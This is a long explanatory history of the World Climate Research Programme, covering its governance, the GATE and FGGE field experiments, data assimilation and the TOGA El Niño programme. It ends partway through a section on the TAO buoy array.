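# The World Climate Research Programme and the long-run coordination of climate research agendas

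## What the World Climate Research Programme is and how it works

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) coordinates international research on the physical climate system, which consists of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land surface, and the heat and water that pass between them. Its three sponsors are the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate; the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies; and the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), the part of UNESCO that deals with marine science. A committee of volunteer scientists sets the programme's goals, with the help of a small secretariat in Geneva.

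Since 1980, climate scientists have organised a great deal of their joint work through the WCRP, including the model comparisons that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on when it assesses climate science for governments. The WCRP runs no laboratories and pays for almost no research. Universities, weather services and government institutes do the work, mostly with money from their own countries.

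### From a conference to a programme

In February 1979 the WMO brought about 350 specialists from 53 countries to Geneva for the first World Climate Conference. They came from agriculture, energy, medicine and economics as well as meteorology. A smaller group of 100 invited experts continued for a second week, and at the end the organisers appealed to all nations to use existing knowledge of climate, to improve that knowledge, and to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes. According to Zillman's *A History of Climate Activities*, the WMO's congress of member states set up a World Climate Programme within about three months, with four branches for data, applications, impacts and research. The member states wanted the research branch to be a joint venture with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), the forerunner of today's ISC. The agreement between the WMO and ICSU took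 effect on 1 January 1980, which is why some accounts date the WCRP to 1979 and others to 1980.

The two sponsors had jointly run the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) since 1967. Its main purpose was better weather forecasting, with climate as a secondary interest. According to a history from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the WCRP took over the climate portion of GARP and its organisation, which consisted of administrative support from the WMO, a small staff, and an independent committee of scientists to do the planning.

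The founders gave the programme two aims, to find out how predictable the climate is and how much people influence it. Slingo, New and colleagues (2018) reviewed the programme for its sponsors in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* and found both aims still valid. The aims are broad enough to last, but they do little to help anyone choose between a survey of the deep ocean and a study of clouds. The sponsors designed the rest of the structure largely to settle who makes such choices.

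### Why the programme has more than one sponsor

The WMO's members are governments (191 states and territories at the time of the 2018 review), but in practice it represents their national weather services, which run observing stations every day and have established contacts in government ministries. ICSU's members were national academies of science and international unions covering whole disciplines, such as geodesy and geophysics. It did not answer to governments or issue forecasts.

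Academic scientists had pressed for ICSU's involvement from the start. In September 1961 the American meteorologist Thomas Malone proposed that a committee within ICSU should lead an international effort in atmospheric research. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, infers that Malone wanted a strong position for university science outside the WMO, which dealt with operational meteorology. Graham Sutton, who headed the British Met Office, held instead that any such programme should belong to the WMO alone. The UN General Assembly turned first to the WMO, in December 1961. A year later, after Malone had lobbied for it in Washington, the Assembly invited ICSU to develop a complementary research programme. Heymann warns that much of this story comes from Malone's own memoirs, so it may somewhat exaggerate his role.

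The compromise was practical. A federation of academies could define a scientific problem without regard to its immediate use in forecasting, but it had no satellites. In GARP, a committee of scientists therefore set policy, while boards of government representatives arranged funding and other support. This arrangement required slow negotiation between two organisations that often disagreed.

The third sponsor, the IOC, joined later. It promotes ocean research and observation among its member states, and it offered to join when the WCRP already had two large ocean programmes. ICSU's executive board accepted to bring in the oceanic side of climate research. All three sponsors then agreed to the terms in WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993), which people in the programme usually call the memorandum of understanding.

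Under the 1993 agreement, the WCRP is a single programme with three sponsors. The sponsors pay into a common fund for its committee and staff and review the agreement every four years, and any of them may end it with two years' notice. They recognise a Joint Scientific Committee as the main body for formulating the programme's scientific goals, and they promise it "a large measure of flexibility". The agreement does not oblige member states to pay for experiments. The WCRP still refers to it for its objectives and the committee's terms of reference.

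### The Joint Scientific Committee and the secretariat

The agreement provides for a Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) of eighteen scientists. Each sponsor submits a list of candidates, and all three sponsors must agree on the members. If they cannot, the sitting committee continues for another year. Members serve an initial term of four years, which can be renewed for two years at a time. The sponsors are supposed to keep a balance between atmospheric, oceanic, hydrological and polar science. The committee elects a chair, a vice-chair and three other officers from its members.

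Members serve alongside their ordinary jobs, and the sponsors provided for travel and subsistence but not a salary. WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026* lists sixteen members from fourteen countries, with Tim Naish of New Zealand as chair. According to the WCRP, those who joined in January 2026 include Paulo Nobre, who coordinates the development of Brazil's Earth system model, and Amanda Maycock, a professor at Leeds who had just finished co-chairing one of the programme's own projects. Members like these do the kind of research the committee hopes to influence, which probably helps it more than any formal authority would.

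The committee's duties are to define the programme's strategy, choose its specific objectives and priorities, review all its parts and report to the sponsors. It meets at least once a year. Between sessions, the secretariat (called the Joint Planning Staff in 1993) prepares plans, organises meetings and follows up decisions. Its office is inside the WMO in Geneva. Under the agreement, its director answers to the committee's chair on scientific matters and to the WMO's Secretary-General on money and administration.

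The committee's decisions in an ordinary year are fairly modest. According to WCRP (2026), members at the April 2026 session approved nominations to the steering groups of several projects and held back two others because they did not do enough to represent the Global South. Members also agreed on a revised 2027 budget and approved a workshop to write the next strategic plan, on the condition that extra money or in-kind support could be found. None of the recorded decisions ordered a laboratory to do anything. The committee has the most control over appointments, since it can decide who leads a project but not what the project's scientists study.

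### Core projects, working groups and project offices

Most of the activity takes place in the core projects. WCRP (2025) defines these as "perpetual research communities", each with a programme of work on one or more research areas and with many panels and smaller projects inside it. They can be large. Slingo and colleagues reported that about 3,000 scientists took part in the activities of SPARC, as the present APARC was then called, and that the other core projects had similar followings. There are six at present, according to WCRP's *The World Climate Research Programme*:

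- APARC (Atmospheric Processes and their Role in Climate) deals with how the atmosphere moves and changes, and how it drives extreme weather.
- CliC (Climate and Cryosphere) covers sea ice, permafrost, mountain ice and the polar regions.
- CLIVAR (Climate and Ocean Variability, Predictability and Change) is the home of ocean research: currents, stored heat, and the ocean's effect on weather patterns.
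- ESMO (Earth System Modelling and Observations) brings together climate models and satellite data.
- GEWEX (Global Energy and Water Exchanges) follows heat, moisture and clouds around the planet.
- RIfS (Regional Information for Society) works on regional climate information that farmers, cities and officials can use.

A steering group directs each core project and sets research priorities for its field within the WCRP's overall strategic plan. Its members are volunteers too. To appoint them, WCRP (2022) requires an open call, two candidates for every vacancy where possible, and a decision by the JSC. No gender should make up more than 60% of a group, and at least a third of the members should live outside high-income countries.

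A working group has a narrower job, usually a single task within a larger body's plan, but a few have mattered far more than their narrow scope suggests. The Working Group on Coupled Modelling, a forum for scientists who build models that combine the ocean and atmosphere, became the base for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the output. Alongside its core projects, the WCRP has Lighthouse Activities, which have limited lifetimes and more immediate aims.

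International project offices arrange meetings, keep records and chase contributions for the core projects and CMIP, which rely on volunteers with full-time jobs. National research funders have supplied much of the offices' support, so part of the programme's administration also depends on national decisions.

### Influence without money or orders

The WCRP's central difficulty is that it is, as Slingo and colleagues write, "not a funding agency, and therefore cannot dictate what work is done". The 1993 agreement had already implied this. The sponsors listed among the programme's functions identifying research priorities "for recommendation to national scientific institutes and funding agencies", and an agency can decline a recommendation.

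Above all, the WCRP offers an agreed plan. Once scientists from many countries have chosen a problem and divided up the work, a national agency that pays for one part can expect to see the results of the others too. Slingo and colleagues called this effect "gearing", meaning that a small sum spent on coordination draws in much larger national investments. A plan also lets researchers tell an agency that their proposed work fills a gap colleagues elsewhere have already identified.

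Common protocols are a stronger tool because they shape how the research itself is done. A protocol is an agreed procedure for a measurement or a model run. Nobody has to follow CMIP's, but if a centre ignores it, others cannot easily compare its results with their own. Data standards work in much the same way. Before weather services could pool their observations, they had to agree on details such as when and how often each day a station should measure the wind. The AIP history describes how an early WCRP project, the International Satellite Cloud Climatology Project, took raw data from several nations' weather satellites and had government and university groups process them. A US government agency managed the central archive, and the WCRP mainly did the planning.

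It can also endorse projects that other people have started, which takes few resources, and hold meetings where scientists agree on plans and protocols. Through these meetings, a core project can mobilise a large community quite quickly. The reputation of its core projects is presumably useful too. Slingo and colleagues heard that some funding agencies recognise the projects' names, and they worried that a reorganisation might put research money at risk.

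The effect of all this is harder to judge. The 2018 panel looked for achievements that would have been impossible without the WCRP and named several, including the CMIP archive and the World Ocean Circulation Experiment. But its evidence came largely from self-assessments and from interviews with the programme's leaders, sponsors and partners, and such interviews cannot test what would have happened otherwise. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer (2019), in *The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) celebrates its 40th anniversary*, are more guarded. They point out that research institutes have their own science policies and that many recent advances could have come about without the WCRP. They credit it with cooperation and sharing between teams. The concession carries some weight because Sommeria had worked at the WMO and the paper marked an anniversary.

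### From an idea to a nationally funded project

The decision to create GEWEX is a useful example because the idea came from inside the WCRP, whereas oceanographers started the big ocean programmes of the 1980s and the WCRP then took them in. Climate models at the time represented the water cycle and the energy that moves with it poorly. Scientists were unsure how much water passed through each part of the cycle worldwide and how more carbon dioxide would affect it.

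The WCRP responded by setting up a project, GEWEX, to define and publicise research priorities on the subject. By 1993 the sponsors had written GEWEX into their agreement as one of the programme's three initial priorities. GEWEX had no money for research, so teams still had to apply to their national funding agencies, which made their own decisions. But applicants could now present their work as part of a worldwide collaboration with long-term objectives, which Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer regard as a strong argument for funding. When enough agencies agreed, the separate projects could together produce something none of them could have produced alone. The 2018 panel counted GEWEX's global datasets among the clearest examples.

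The goal thus came from the centre, the money came from national budgets, and the WCRP connected the two. The GEWEX story does not include a case where an agency turned a proposal down or would have funded it anyway, so it is difficult to tell how often the argument changed a funding decision.

National teams also approach the centre, for example to seek CLIVAR's endorsement. CLIVAR's *Endorsed Projects and Activities* describes its research as funded "mostly from national sources" and lists help in obtaining national recognition and funding as one reason outside groups seek endorsement. Under CLIVAR's *Endorsement Criteria and Process*, a team sends the project office a description of its objectives, scope and duration, the benefits it expects for each side, and any financial implications. The office asks the steering group and relevant panels for comment, then replies on behalf of the co-chairs,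 within two months if possible, to say what form of endorsement or collaboration CLIVAR is willing to give. Applicants can show this reply to their funder. Their requests are evidence that they expect endorsement to help, but not that it affects funders' decisions.

The WCRP also uses endorsement in its newer work. It invites projects to apply for endorsement under its Global Precipitation Experiment, a Lighthouse Activity, on the grounds that major gaps in observing, understanding and modelling precipitation still limit forecasts despite decades of work by GEWEX, CLIVAR and others. Among other conditions, a project must focus on precipitation and involve at least two countries. A team therefore has to find a foreign partner, and quite possibly a second source of money, before it applies.

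## The GARP field experiments of 1974 and 1979

Before founding the WCRP, the WMO and ICSU ran two large field experiments under GARP. The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE) studied storm clouds over the tropical Atlantic in the summer of 1974. The First GARP Global Experiment (FGGE), also known as the Global Weather Experiment, tried to observe the whole atmosphere for a year, from December 1978 to November 1979. GARP's committee of scientists led the planning, and individual countries supplied the ships, aircraft and satellites. The experiments are therefore an early test of what such a committee can achieve, although governments also had Cold War reasons to pay for them that had little to do with the committee.

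### Six years of negotiation

GARP grew out of a search for a peaceful joint project in space for the United States and the Soviet Union. Early in 1961 Bruno Rossi, a physicist who advised President Kennedy's science adviser, asked his MIT colleague Jule Charney for ideas. Charney, who had led the first successful experiments in forecasting weather by computer, called Thomas Malone. According to Heymann, the two met other leading meteorologists and then proposed a joint study of global weather processes, which would lead to better forecasts and perhaps eventually to control of the weather. Few meteorologists seriously believed in weather control, but it appealed to politicians and the armed forces.

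The White House meant to present the plan to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but the summit went badly and Kennedy took the plan to the United Nations instead. In his speech there on 25 September, he proposed that all nations cooperate in predicting the weather. The UN resolutions that followed brought in the WMO and then ICSU.

Charney worked out what the scientists would do. Weather services knew too little about the air over the oceans, the tropics and the southern hemisphere, which made forecasts worse everywhere because the atmosphere is a single system. He argued in 1962 that no conceivable number of extra weather stations and ships could fill the gaps. He proposed spending five to ten years on new instruments for satellites, balloons and buoys, then measuring the entire atmosphere once or twice a day for several weeks or months. Modellers would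 use the results to build and test better forecasting models. One attraction, presumably, was that governments could pay for the plan once without promising to keep it going.

The slowest negotiations were within ICSU, over which of its bodies should run the programme. The US national committee wanted a special committee like the one that had run the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Many ICSU officials wanted several scientific unions to share control, while the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics wanted sole control. In November 1963 ICSU chose a committee with members from four unions and five associations, and made the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin its chairman.

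Bolin thought the committee was far too unwieldy to start anything ambitious. At a meeting in Florence in May 1964 he persuaded it to back the US proposal, the only detailed one any country had submitted, and then to replace itself with a working group under ICSU's space research committee. The geophysics union's president, Joseph Kaplan, objected, and ICSU gave the job back to his union. But Kaplan and ICSU's president then let Bolin help choose a small committee under the union, with Malone as secretary and two Soviet scientists among the members. The committee met only three times, while Charney, Bolin and various working groups did the technical planning. ICSU and the WMO launched GARP in October 1967.

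Some meteorologists disliked this. Reginald Sutcliffe of Britain complained that a few hand-picked theorists would press on with their own programmes when the field needed broad encouragement. His description seems accurate, since the goals did come from a small group with a strong American element. However, Heymann's account of these years relies on Bolin's letters, which contain little about why Bolin's opponents objected.

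### The problem of tropical clouds

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates average conditions in each one. In the 1960s these boxes were far too large to represent individual storm clouds. Tall clouds over warm tropical oceans carry large amounts of heat and moisture upwards, which affects winds across the region and beyond. Modellers therefore needed a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of many clouds from the average conditions around them. To develop one, they had to measure the clouds and their surroundings at the same time.

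GARP's planners divided tropical weather into four scales (Zhang, Wallace and colleagues, 2022, *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic*). Scale A covered large atmospheric waves, B covered clusters of clouds, C covered the groups of storms within a cluster, and D covered single convective cells, in which warm air rises and rain falls. One set of experiments would examine how A and B affected each other, and another how B, C and D did.

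This scheme determined where the ships went. Stations and ships across the Atlantic and part of Africa observed the largest scale. Off West Africa, the organisers placed ships in a large hexagon with a smaller hexagon inside it, so that weather balloons released at the corners could measure the air flowing in and out. Radars on four ships, together with aircraft flying through the clouds, recorded the smallest scale. Zhang and colleagues match the two hexagons to scales B and C, but Jenney, Houze and colleagues (2025), in *Celebrating 50 Years since GATE*, say that in the final phase the inner hexagon was for scale B and a triangle of ships was for scale C.

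### From the Marshall Islands to Dakar

The planners originally wanted to work in the Pacific. In August 1966, a group of American scientists chaired by Charney met in Boulder, Colorado, and favored the Marshall Islands. An international conference near Stockholm agreed the next year. The area had frequent storms and lay clear of the monsoons, which would have complicated the results. The planners also assumed they could use the atolls of Kwajalein and Eniwetok as bases.

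In March 1970, however, a planning conference in Brussels recommended the Atlantic. Its report said only that an experiment in the Marshall Islands would probably not attract enough international support by 1974. Zhang and colleagues found a better explanation among Charney's papers at MIT. In a memorandum to the US National Research Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ruled out using the Marshall Islands to support ships or aircraft. Without nearby bases, ships and aircraft would have spent too long travelling, at a much higher cost. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorandum amounted to a veto, since most participating countries could no longer reasonably consider the site. The Atlantic had a much more practical base in Dakar, Senegal.

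Japan then withdrew and proposed its own Air Mass Transformation Experiment in the East China Sea, which took place in 1974 and 1975 and also appeared in GARP's publications. The committee could not make the US military open its bases or Japan stay in the Atlantic project, but it could move the scientific plan to the new ocean. The plan kept its four scales, and although the African monsoon affected the new site, it did no serious harm. In 1992–93 scientists finally ran a similar but smaller campaign, TOGA COARE, in the western Pacific.

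### What GATE measured and found

More than 5,000 people from 72 countries took part in GATE between June and September 1974, with 39 ships and 13 aircraft. They worked in three phases of about three weeks each, with breaks in port. At the control centre in Dakar, the American Joachim Kuettner and his Soviet deputy, Yuri Tarbaev, led daily flight planning. The countries followed a common plan but kept their own rules on board. Soviet ships carried many women, but female students from American universities could not work on US ships, and one of them, Lesley Julian, took legal action to get a place.

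The planners were most surprised by the radar finding that large, organised storm systems made up much of the cloud population over the ocean. These systems have towers of rapidly rising air and a broad, layered region that produces steadier, or stratiform, rain. Jenney and colleagues report that the layered region supplied about 40% of the rain. Melting and evaporation cooled the air beneath it, so storms warmed the upper atmosphere more, relative to the lower levels, than scientists had thought. Aircraft measurements also showed that vertical air currents in the storms were weaker than those over land by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

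These findings showed that the parameterisations of the time, which treated tropical convection as a collection of individual clouds, left out an important kind of storm. A model could produce the right amount of rain and still warm the air at the wrong height, which affected the winds it simulated. GATE gave modellers measurements for checking their formulas but no ready-made replacement, so it influenced models less directly than it influenced knowledge of clouds.

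Salt on aircraft sensors sometimes made temperature readings too high, and weather instruments on the ocean moorings worked only about half the time. Even so, Jenney and colleagues count 338 refereed papers in the 15 years after GATE, not including 104 articles that Soviet scientists published in Russian. An earlier count found only 95, mainly because it missed many journals. Jenney's co-authors include GATE veterans, who may be biased in its favor, but the measurements of rain and air currents are strong evidence of its scientific value.

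### A year of observing the whole planet

FGGE was closer to Charney's original idea. According to the Boletín OMM, the WMO's Spanish-language bulletin, a 1967 study conference in Sweden outlined it as two experiments, the second a complete global experiment. NASA scientists later used computer simulations to compare possible observing systems. *Simulation Studies and the Design of the First GARP Global Experiment* (Jastrow and Halem, 1973) describes these studies as a way to show planners what untested instruments might achieve. Such simulations suggested that satellite temperature measurements would improve forecasts substantially if they were accurate enough.

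FGGE was built on the World Weather Watch, the WMO's existing network of national weather stations and satellites. The Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program Plan for Fiscal Years 1980 and 1981* (1980), a report to the US Congress, says that nearly all of the WMO's 147 member countries took part through this network. Some 67 countries and seven international institutions also made special contributions to FGGE and its associated regional studies.

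| Component | What it measured | Who supplied or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Polar-orbiting satellites | Temperature and moisture at many heights | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| Five geostationary satellites | Cloud movements, which indicate winds | The United States, Japan and the European Space Agency |
| More than 300 drifting buoys | Air pressure and sea temperature in the southern oceans | Eight countries, with others helping to deploy them |
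| About 40 tropical ships | Wind, temperature and humidity above the ship, twice a day | The Soviet Union (13 ships), the United States (6), India (4) and others |
| Long-range aircraft | The same quantities, from instruments dropped by parachute | The United States |
| High-altitude balloons | Wind and temperature at about 14 km | The United States, with a French system to locate them |
| Airliners | Wind and temperature along their routes | Airlines from several countries; the Netherlands processed much of the data |

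No country could afford to run all of this at full strength for a year. The organisers therefore set two special observing periods, roughly January–February and May–June 1979, and scheduled most of the extra balloons and flights for them. For a month within each period, American aircraft flew six long routes a day near the equator. The US weather centre received an average of about 2,200 upper-air reports a day in the build-up year and 2,846 in the busiest part of the second period.

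Most of the tropical ships used a new wind-finding system that Saudi Arabia, the United States and two UN programmes had paid for through the WMO. Finland agreed to process the data. The United States ran a temporary weather station at Eniwetok, one of the atolls that GATE's planners had hoped to use.

The Soviet Union had promised one of the five geostationary satellites. When it announced that the satellite would be late, NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation saved the plan by paying to move an older American satellite, a spare already in orbit, over the Indian Ocean. The United States could operate only two such satellites at once, so the European Space Agency received the data in Spain with an antenna the Americans supplied.

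### Buoys in the southern oceans

Drifting buoys filled the worst gap in the network, the lack of surface air pressure readings from the far southern oceans, which few ships crossed. Forecasters needed these readings as well as satellite estimates of how temperature changed with height. Each buoy sent its readings to an American satellite, which used French equipment to work out the buoy's position.

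A special Committee of Participants, chaired by John Garrett of Canada (WMO, 1979), planned the buoy system. The committee set common standards, including an accuracy of 1 hectopascal (hPa) for air pressure, but let countries build different types of buoy. It aimed to have 300 buoys working in each special observing period. Looking back after 25 years, Coughlan, Smith and Zillman call the programme one of FGGE's great successes and report that about 368 buoys were deployed during the year.

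That total makes the network look somewhat better than it was. The US plan reports 193 buoys launched by 12 February 1979, with 165 working, so the network was still far short of its target well into the first special period. Buoys transmitted for an average of 196 days but gave reliable data for only about 152. Some remote areas were too expensive to reach by ship, so the organisers had to wait for buoys to drift there. Oceanographers also regretted that many buoys lacked drogues, underwater sails that make a buoy follow the current instead of the wind.

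Even an incomplete network changed the weather maps considerably. Coughlan and colleagues cite a 1979 study which found that the buoys often showed low-pressure centres at high southern latitudes to be at least 20 hPa deeper than forecasters would have drawn them without the data. An error of that size could make a severe storm look ordinary on the map.

### How scattered readings become a global map

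Satellites, balloons and buoys measure different things at different times and places. Forecasters combine these measurements using a method called data assimilation. A model first predicts the weather a few hours ahead. A computer then compares the prediction with the readings that have arrived and corrects it. The corrected version, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

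The size of each correction depends on how much the forecasters trust the two sources. Suppose the model predicts a pressure of 980 hPa with a typical error of 5 hPa, while a buoy reads 970 hPa with a typical error of 1 hPa. If the errors are unbiased and unrelated, the best weight for the buoy's reading is

$$w = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.96.$$

The analysis therefore moves about 96% of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 970.4 hPa. A full system also adjusts nearby areas and is designed to keep wind, temperature and pressure consistent. One buoy can therefore improve the map over a wide area, but a poor satellite reading can also spread errors widely.

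FGGE produced more data than any single centre could prepare, so the organisers divided the initial work among 22 centres. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in Britain and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton then produced global analyses. The work ran late, and by April 1980 the centres had prepared only about three months of research data.

### Whether the new data improved forecasts

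The usual way to test the value of one kind of data is to run the same forecasts with and without it, then compare both with the weather that followed. Results from before FGGE were discouraging. In *The Impact of Satellite Soundings on the National Meteorological Center's Analysis*, Tracton, Desmarais and colleagues (1980) tested temperature soundings from two earlier satellites and found little effect on northern hemisphere forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. Weather balloons already covered much of the northern land, which makes this result less surprising.

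NASA researchers led by Halem reported in 1982 that satellite data improved forecasts from the first special observing period of FGGE. In *Forecast Impact of Components of the FGGE Observing System* (1984), Kalnay, Atlas and colleagues repeated the test for both summer and winter with an improved assimilation system. The new system made better use of the fine vertical detail in balloon measurements, which improved forecasts made without satellite data. Adding satellite data therefore helped slightly less than before, apparently because part of the original gain had come from poor use of the non-satellite observations.

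*A case study of the sensitivity of forecast skill to data* (Baker, Atlas and colleagues, 1983) found that, in a single case from 21 January 1979, one set of infrared temperature estimates from the new TIROS-N satellite seriously degraded results that otherwise relied on balloons. One case cannot show how often this happened, but it does show that the method of converting raw satellite signals into temperatures mattered, as well as the satellite itself.

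Satellites made the clearest difference to analyses of the southern oceans. *Impact of satellite-based data on FGGE general circulation statistics* compares month-long analyses with and without the satellite-based data. Global winds and temperatures were similar overall, but the differences were larger over the southern oceans, where satellites filled gaps. Winds were generally a little stronger without the satellite-based data. These differences do not establish which analysis is right, and independent readings were scarcest over the southern oceans. The buoy results are more persuasive on this point because the buoys measured pressure directly.

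Together, these tests support a strong claim about the southern hemisphere and a weaker one about short forecasts in the north. They also show the value of a shared data set. ECMWF's *Annual Seminar on Data Assimilation Systems and Observing System Experiments* (September 1984) included talks on the British, Japanese, Australian, American and European systems. Each centre could try its own methods on the same year of weather, which made disagreements about satellites much easier to investigate.

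### Why many climate records start in 1979

Climate scientists often begin their global records in 1979 because satellite coverage had just become much more complete. TIROS-N, launched in October 1978, was the first of a new series of weather satellites that measured temperature at many heights. NASA's Nimbus-7, launched the same month, carried an instrument that could observe the oceans through cloud. In early 1979, geostationary satellites were in place all around the equator. *Global observations and forecast skill* (2005) also divides the record at 1979, and its experiments treat 1950–1979 as a period of mainly ground-based observation.

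The date matters particularly for reanalysis, in which a centre runs old observations through one modern assimilation system to produce a consistent history of the weather. If the history begins before global satellite coverage, the sudden change in the data when that coverage starts can look like a change in the climate. Starting in 1979 avoids the largest of these jumps, although later changes of satellite can still cause smaller ones.

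FGGE's organisers also left an unusually full archive for that first year. ECMWF reanalysed the two special observing periods in the 1980s, but as of April 1989 it had no plans to reanalyse the rest of the year. Coughlan and colleagues report that ECMWF, NOAA and others returned to the original data for their global reanalyses in the 1990s. FGGE was not the only reason for the date. TIROS-N and Nimbus-7 might well have flown in 1978 without GARP, since TIROS-N belonged to a series meant for routine forecasting and NASA did not fund Nimbus-7 as part of the experiment.

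### What the Cold War paid for

Zhang and colleagues see GATE's funding as a side effect of the Cold War. American leaders wanted a project they could share with the Soviet Union, and they were already spending heavily on satellites and atmospheric research. In 1962 a US National Academy of Sciences report recommended raising annual spending on atmospheric research from $217 million to $605 million within a decade. Heymann notes that Robert White, a senior American science administrator, later called GARP "a case of science taking advantage of a political situation". ICSU's scientists probably could not have raised such sums through the quality of their plans alone.

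Rivalry explains less about FGGE. When President Carter sent the 1980 plan to Congress, he stressed energy use and the value of exchanging weather data. No country, including the United States, could observe the whole world by itself. Many smaller countries had a similar interest, since a modest contribution gave them access to global observations. Basil Mason, who ran the British Met Office, had vehemently opposed GARP in 1967, yet by 1979 Britain was supplying buoys. Cold War politics probably account for GARP's early momentum and much of its most expensive equipment, but weather services also had practical reasons to join.

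The scientists' committees coordinated these contributions. American researchers had organised smaller tropical experiments in the 1960s, one of them with a single ship. GATE needed dozens of ships in a fixed pattern, and the value of each depended on the others being in place. FGGE required similar agreement about timing, accuracy and data. Both experiments needed a common plan, but nobody ran them without GARP, so it is unclear whether a less formal arrangement would have failed.

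The buoy programme is perhaps the best evidence of coordination, because it relied less on the superpowers. Of the eight countries on the Committee of Participants, six supplied buoys and the other two, Argentina and Chile, agreed to help deploy them. The countries that set the standards therefore also had to do much of the work of meeting them.

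## The TOGA programme and the prediction of El Niño

GARP was mainly about weather. The WCRP's first large climate programme was the Tropical Ocean Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA), which ran from 1985 to 1994. It dealt mostly with El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall in many parts of the world. In 1982 a very strong El Niño developed almost unnoticed. By the end of 1994 about 70 moored buoys were reporting from the equatorial Pacific, and several groups were publishing regular forecasts. American agencies did a great deal of this work, which makes it harder to tell what the international programme added.

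### How El Niño develops

*El Niño and the Delayed Action Oscillator*, by Boutle, Taylor and Römer, describes the normal state of the Pacific. The trade winds blow from east to west along the equator and push warm surface water towards Indonesia. The thermocline, a narrow layer about 100 metres down, separates the warm surface water from the cold water below. The winds make this layer deeper in the west and shallower in the east, so cold water rises easily to the surface off South America, where its nutrients support large fisheries. The sea surface is about 8°C warmer in the west than in the east.

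This temperature difference helps keep the winds blowing. Air rises over the warm western Pacific, where pressure is low and rain is heavy, and sinks over the cool east, where pressure is high. In the 1960s the meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes realised that this link between sea temperature and wind could also make a small warming grow. If the eastern Pacific warms slightly, the pressure difference shrinks and the trade winds weaken. Less warm water then moves west, the thermocline in the east deepens, and the water rising there is warmer. The surface warms further, which weakens the winds again.

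Bjerknes had linked El Niño to the Southern Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure across the Pacific that Gilbert Walker had found while trying to forecast the Indian monsoon. Scientists now call the combined cycle ENSO (El Niño–Southern Oscillation). El Niño is the warm phase, which returns every two to seven years, and La Niña is the cold phase.

Bjerknes's feedback did not explain what starts or ends an event. In 1975 Klaus Wyrtki of the University of Hawaii proposed that strong trade winds pile up warm water in the west, which surges back east when the winds weaken. He and his colleagues used this idea to make the first El Niño forecast, and research ships went to the coasts of Ecuador and Peru to observe the event, but no El Niño came.

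### The missed event of 1982–83

The US National Research Council's *Learning to Predict Climate Variations Associated with El Nino* (1996) gives two reasons why scientists were slow to recognise the 1982 El Niño. The El Chichón volcano in Mexico erupted that year, and its haze made satellite measurements of sea temperature unreliable. Scientists also expected warming to appear off South America around April and then spread west, as it typically had in six earlier events, but the 1982 event did not begin this way.

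A few research moorings on the equator recorded the thermocline sinking, but moorings of that period generally stored their readings on tape, so the data were of little use for following an event as it happened.

American planners had considered a rapid response, in which researchers would begin intensive observations once an El Niño started. They gave this up in favour of watching the Pacific continuously, with data arriving in real time. *A review of ENSO theories* (Wang, 2018) says that the missed 1982–83 El Niño also drew the international research community into the subject, after years in which Bjerknes's work had received little attention. This is slightly overstated, since American agencies had funded several Pacific programmes in the 1970s, but the event gave planners an example of failure that everyone could understand.

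### Goals, money and the division of labour

In 1981 the WCRP's committee and an international oceanographic committee set up a joint study group on year-to-year climate variations. Two years later they created a steering group for TOGA, chaired by the oceanographer Adrian Gill. Meanwhile, American scientists were writing their own plan, which dealt only with El Niño in the Pacific. Gill's group widened that plan to cover all the tropical oceans and the global atmosphere.

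The 1985 international plan set scientists three objectives. They were to find out how predictable the tropical oceans and the atmosphere were over months to years, and to test whether coupled ocean-atmosphere models could make such predictions. If so, they would work out what observing system routine forecasts would need.

El Niño's irregularity was an argument for an open-ended programme, but governments wanted a completion date, so the planners settled on ten years. The National Research Council describes this as perhaps the shortest period that would cover more than one El Niño cycle and the longest that the sponsors were likely to approve.

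The wider objectives proved too ambitious. According to the National Research Council, neither the United States nor other countries had enough money for them, and nobody made a great effort to divide the additional work among the participants. In practice, TOGA returned to something close to the original American plan. The Council's panel had advised the US programme for ten years, so it may favour the American version, but it also criticises the American side of the programme.

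In 1987, the WMO and IOC set up an Intergovernmental TOGA Board to bring together governments that could supply resources. It eventually had 18 members. US agencies spent more than $230 million directly on TOGA over the decade, about half of what all 18 countries contributed. This total excludes satellites, ship time and aircraft time, so the full cost was considerably higher.

Other countries took on particular jobs. Australia, France and Japan helped run a scheme in which merchant ships dropped disposable thermometers into the sea. Ecuador, the Maldives, Papua New Guinea and Yemen ran important weather-balloon stations. France, India, Britain and ECMWF operated data centres. The United States hosted the international project office in Boulder, Colorado, until it moved to Geneva in 1987. The office's implementation plan set common targets, such as measuring monthly tropical winds to within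 0.5 metres per second.

TOGA also improved on FGGE's drifting buoys, which followed currents poorly. Three American laboratories built competing designs, and after several years of trials TOGA and the World Ocean Circulation Experiment published a standard design in 1991. One sailor could launch it from a merchant ship, and it cost a third as much to track as the old design. Fourteen countries contributed to the programme, which by the end of 1994 had roughly met its target of 250 drifters in the tropical Pacific.

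### Building the TAO array

TOGA's planners at first expected to measure winds with a US Navy satellite from about 1990, and temperatures below the surface with drifting chains of thermometers. They did not yet intend to string moored buoys across the whole Pacific. The satellite project was cancelled, and the wind instrument only reached orbit in August 1996, on a Japanese satellite. The drifting chains worked badly, and the programme abandoned them in late 1986.

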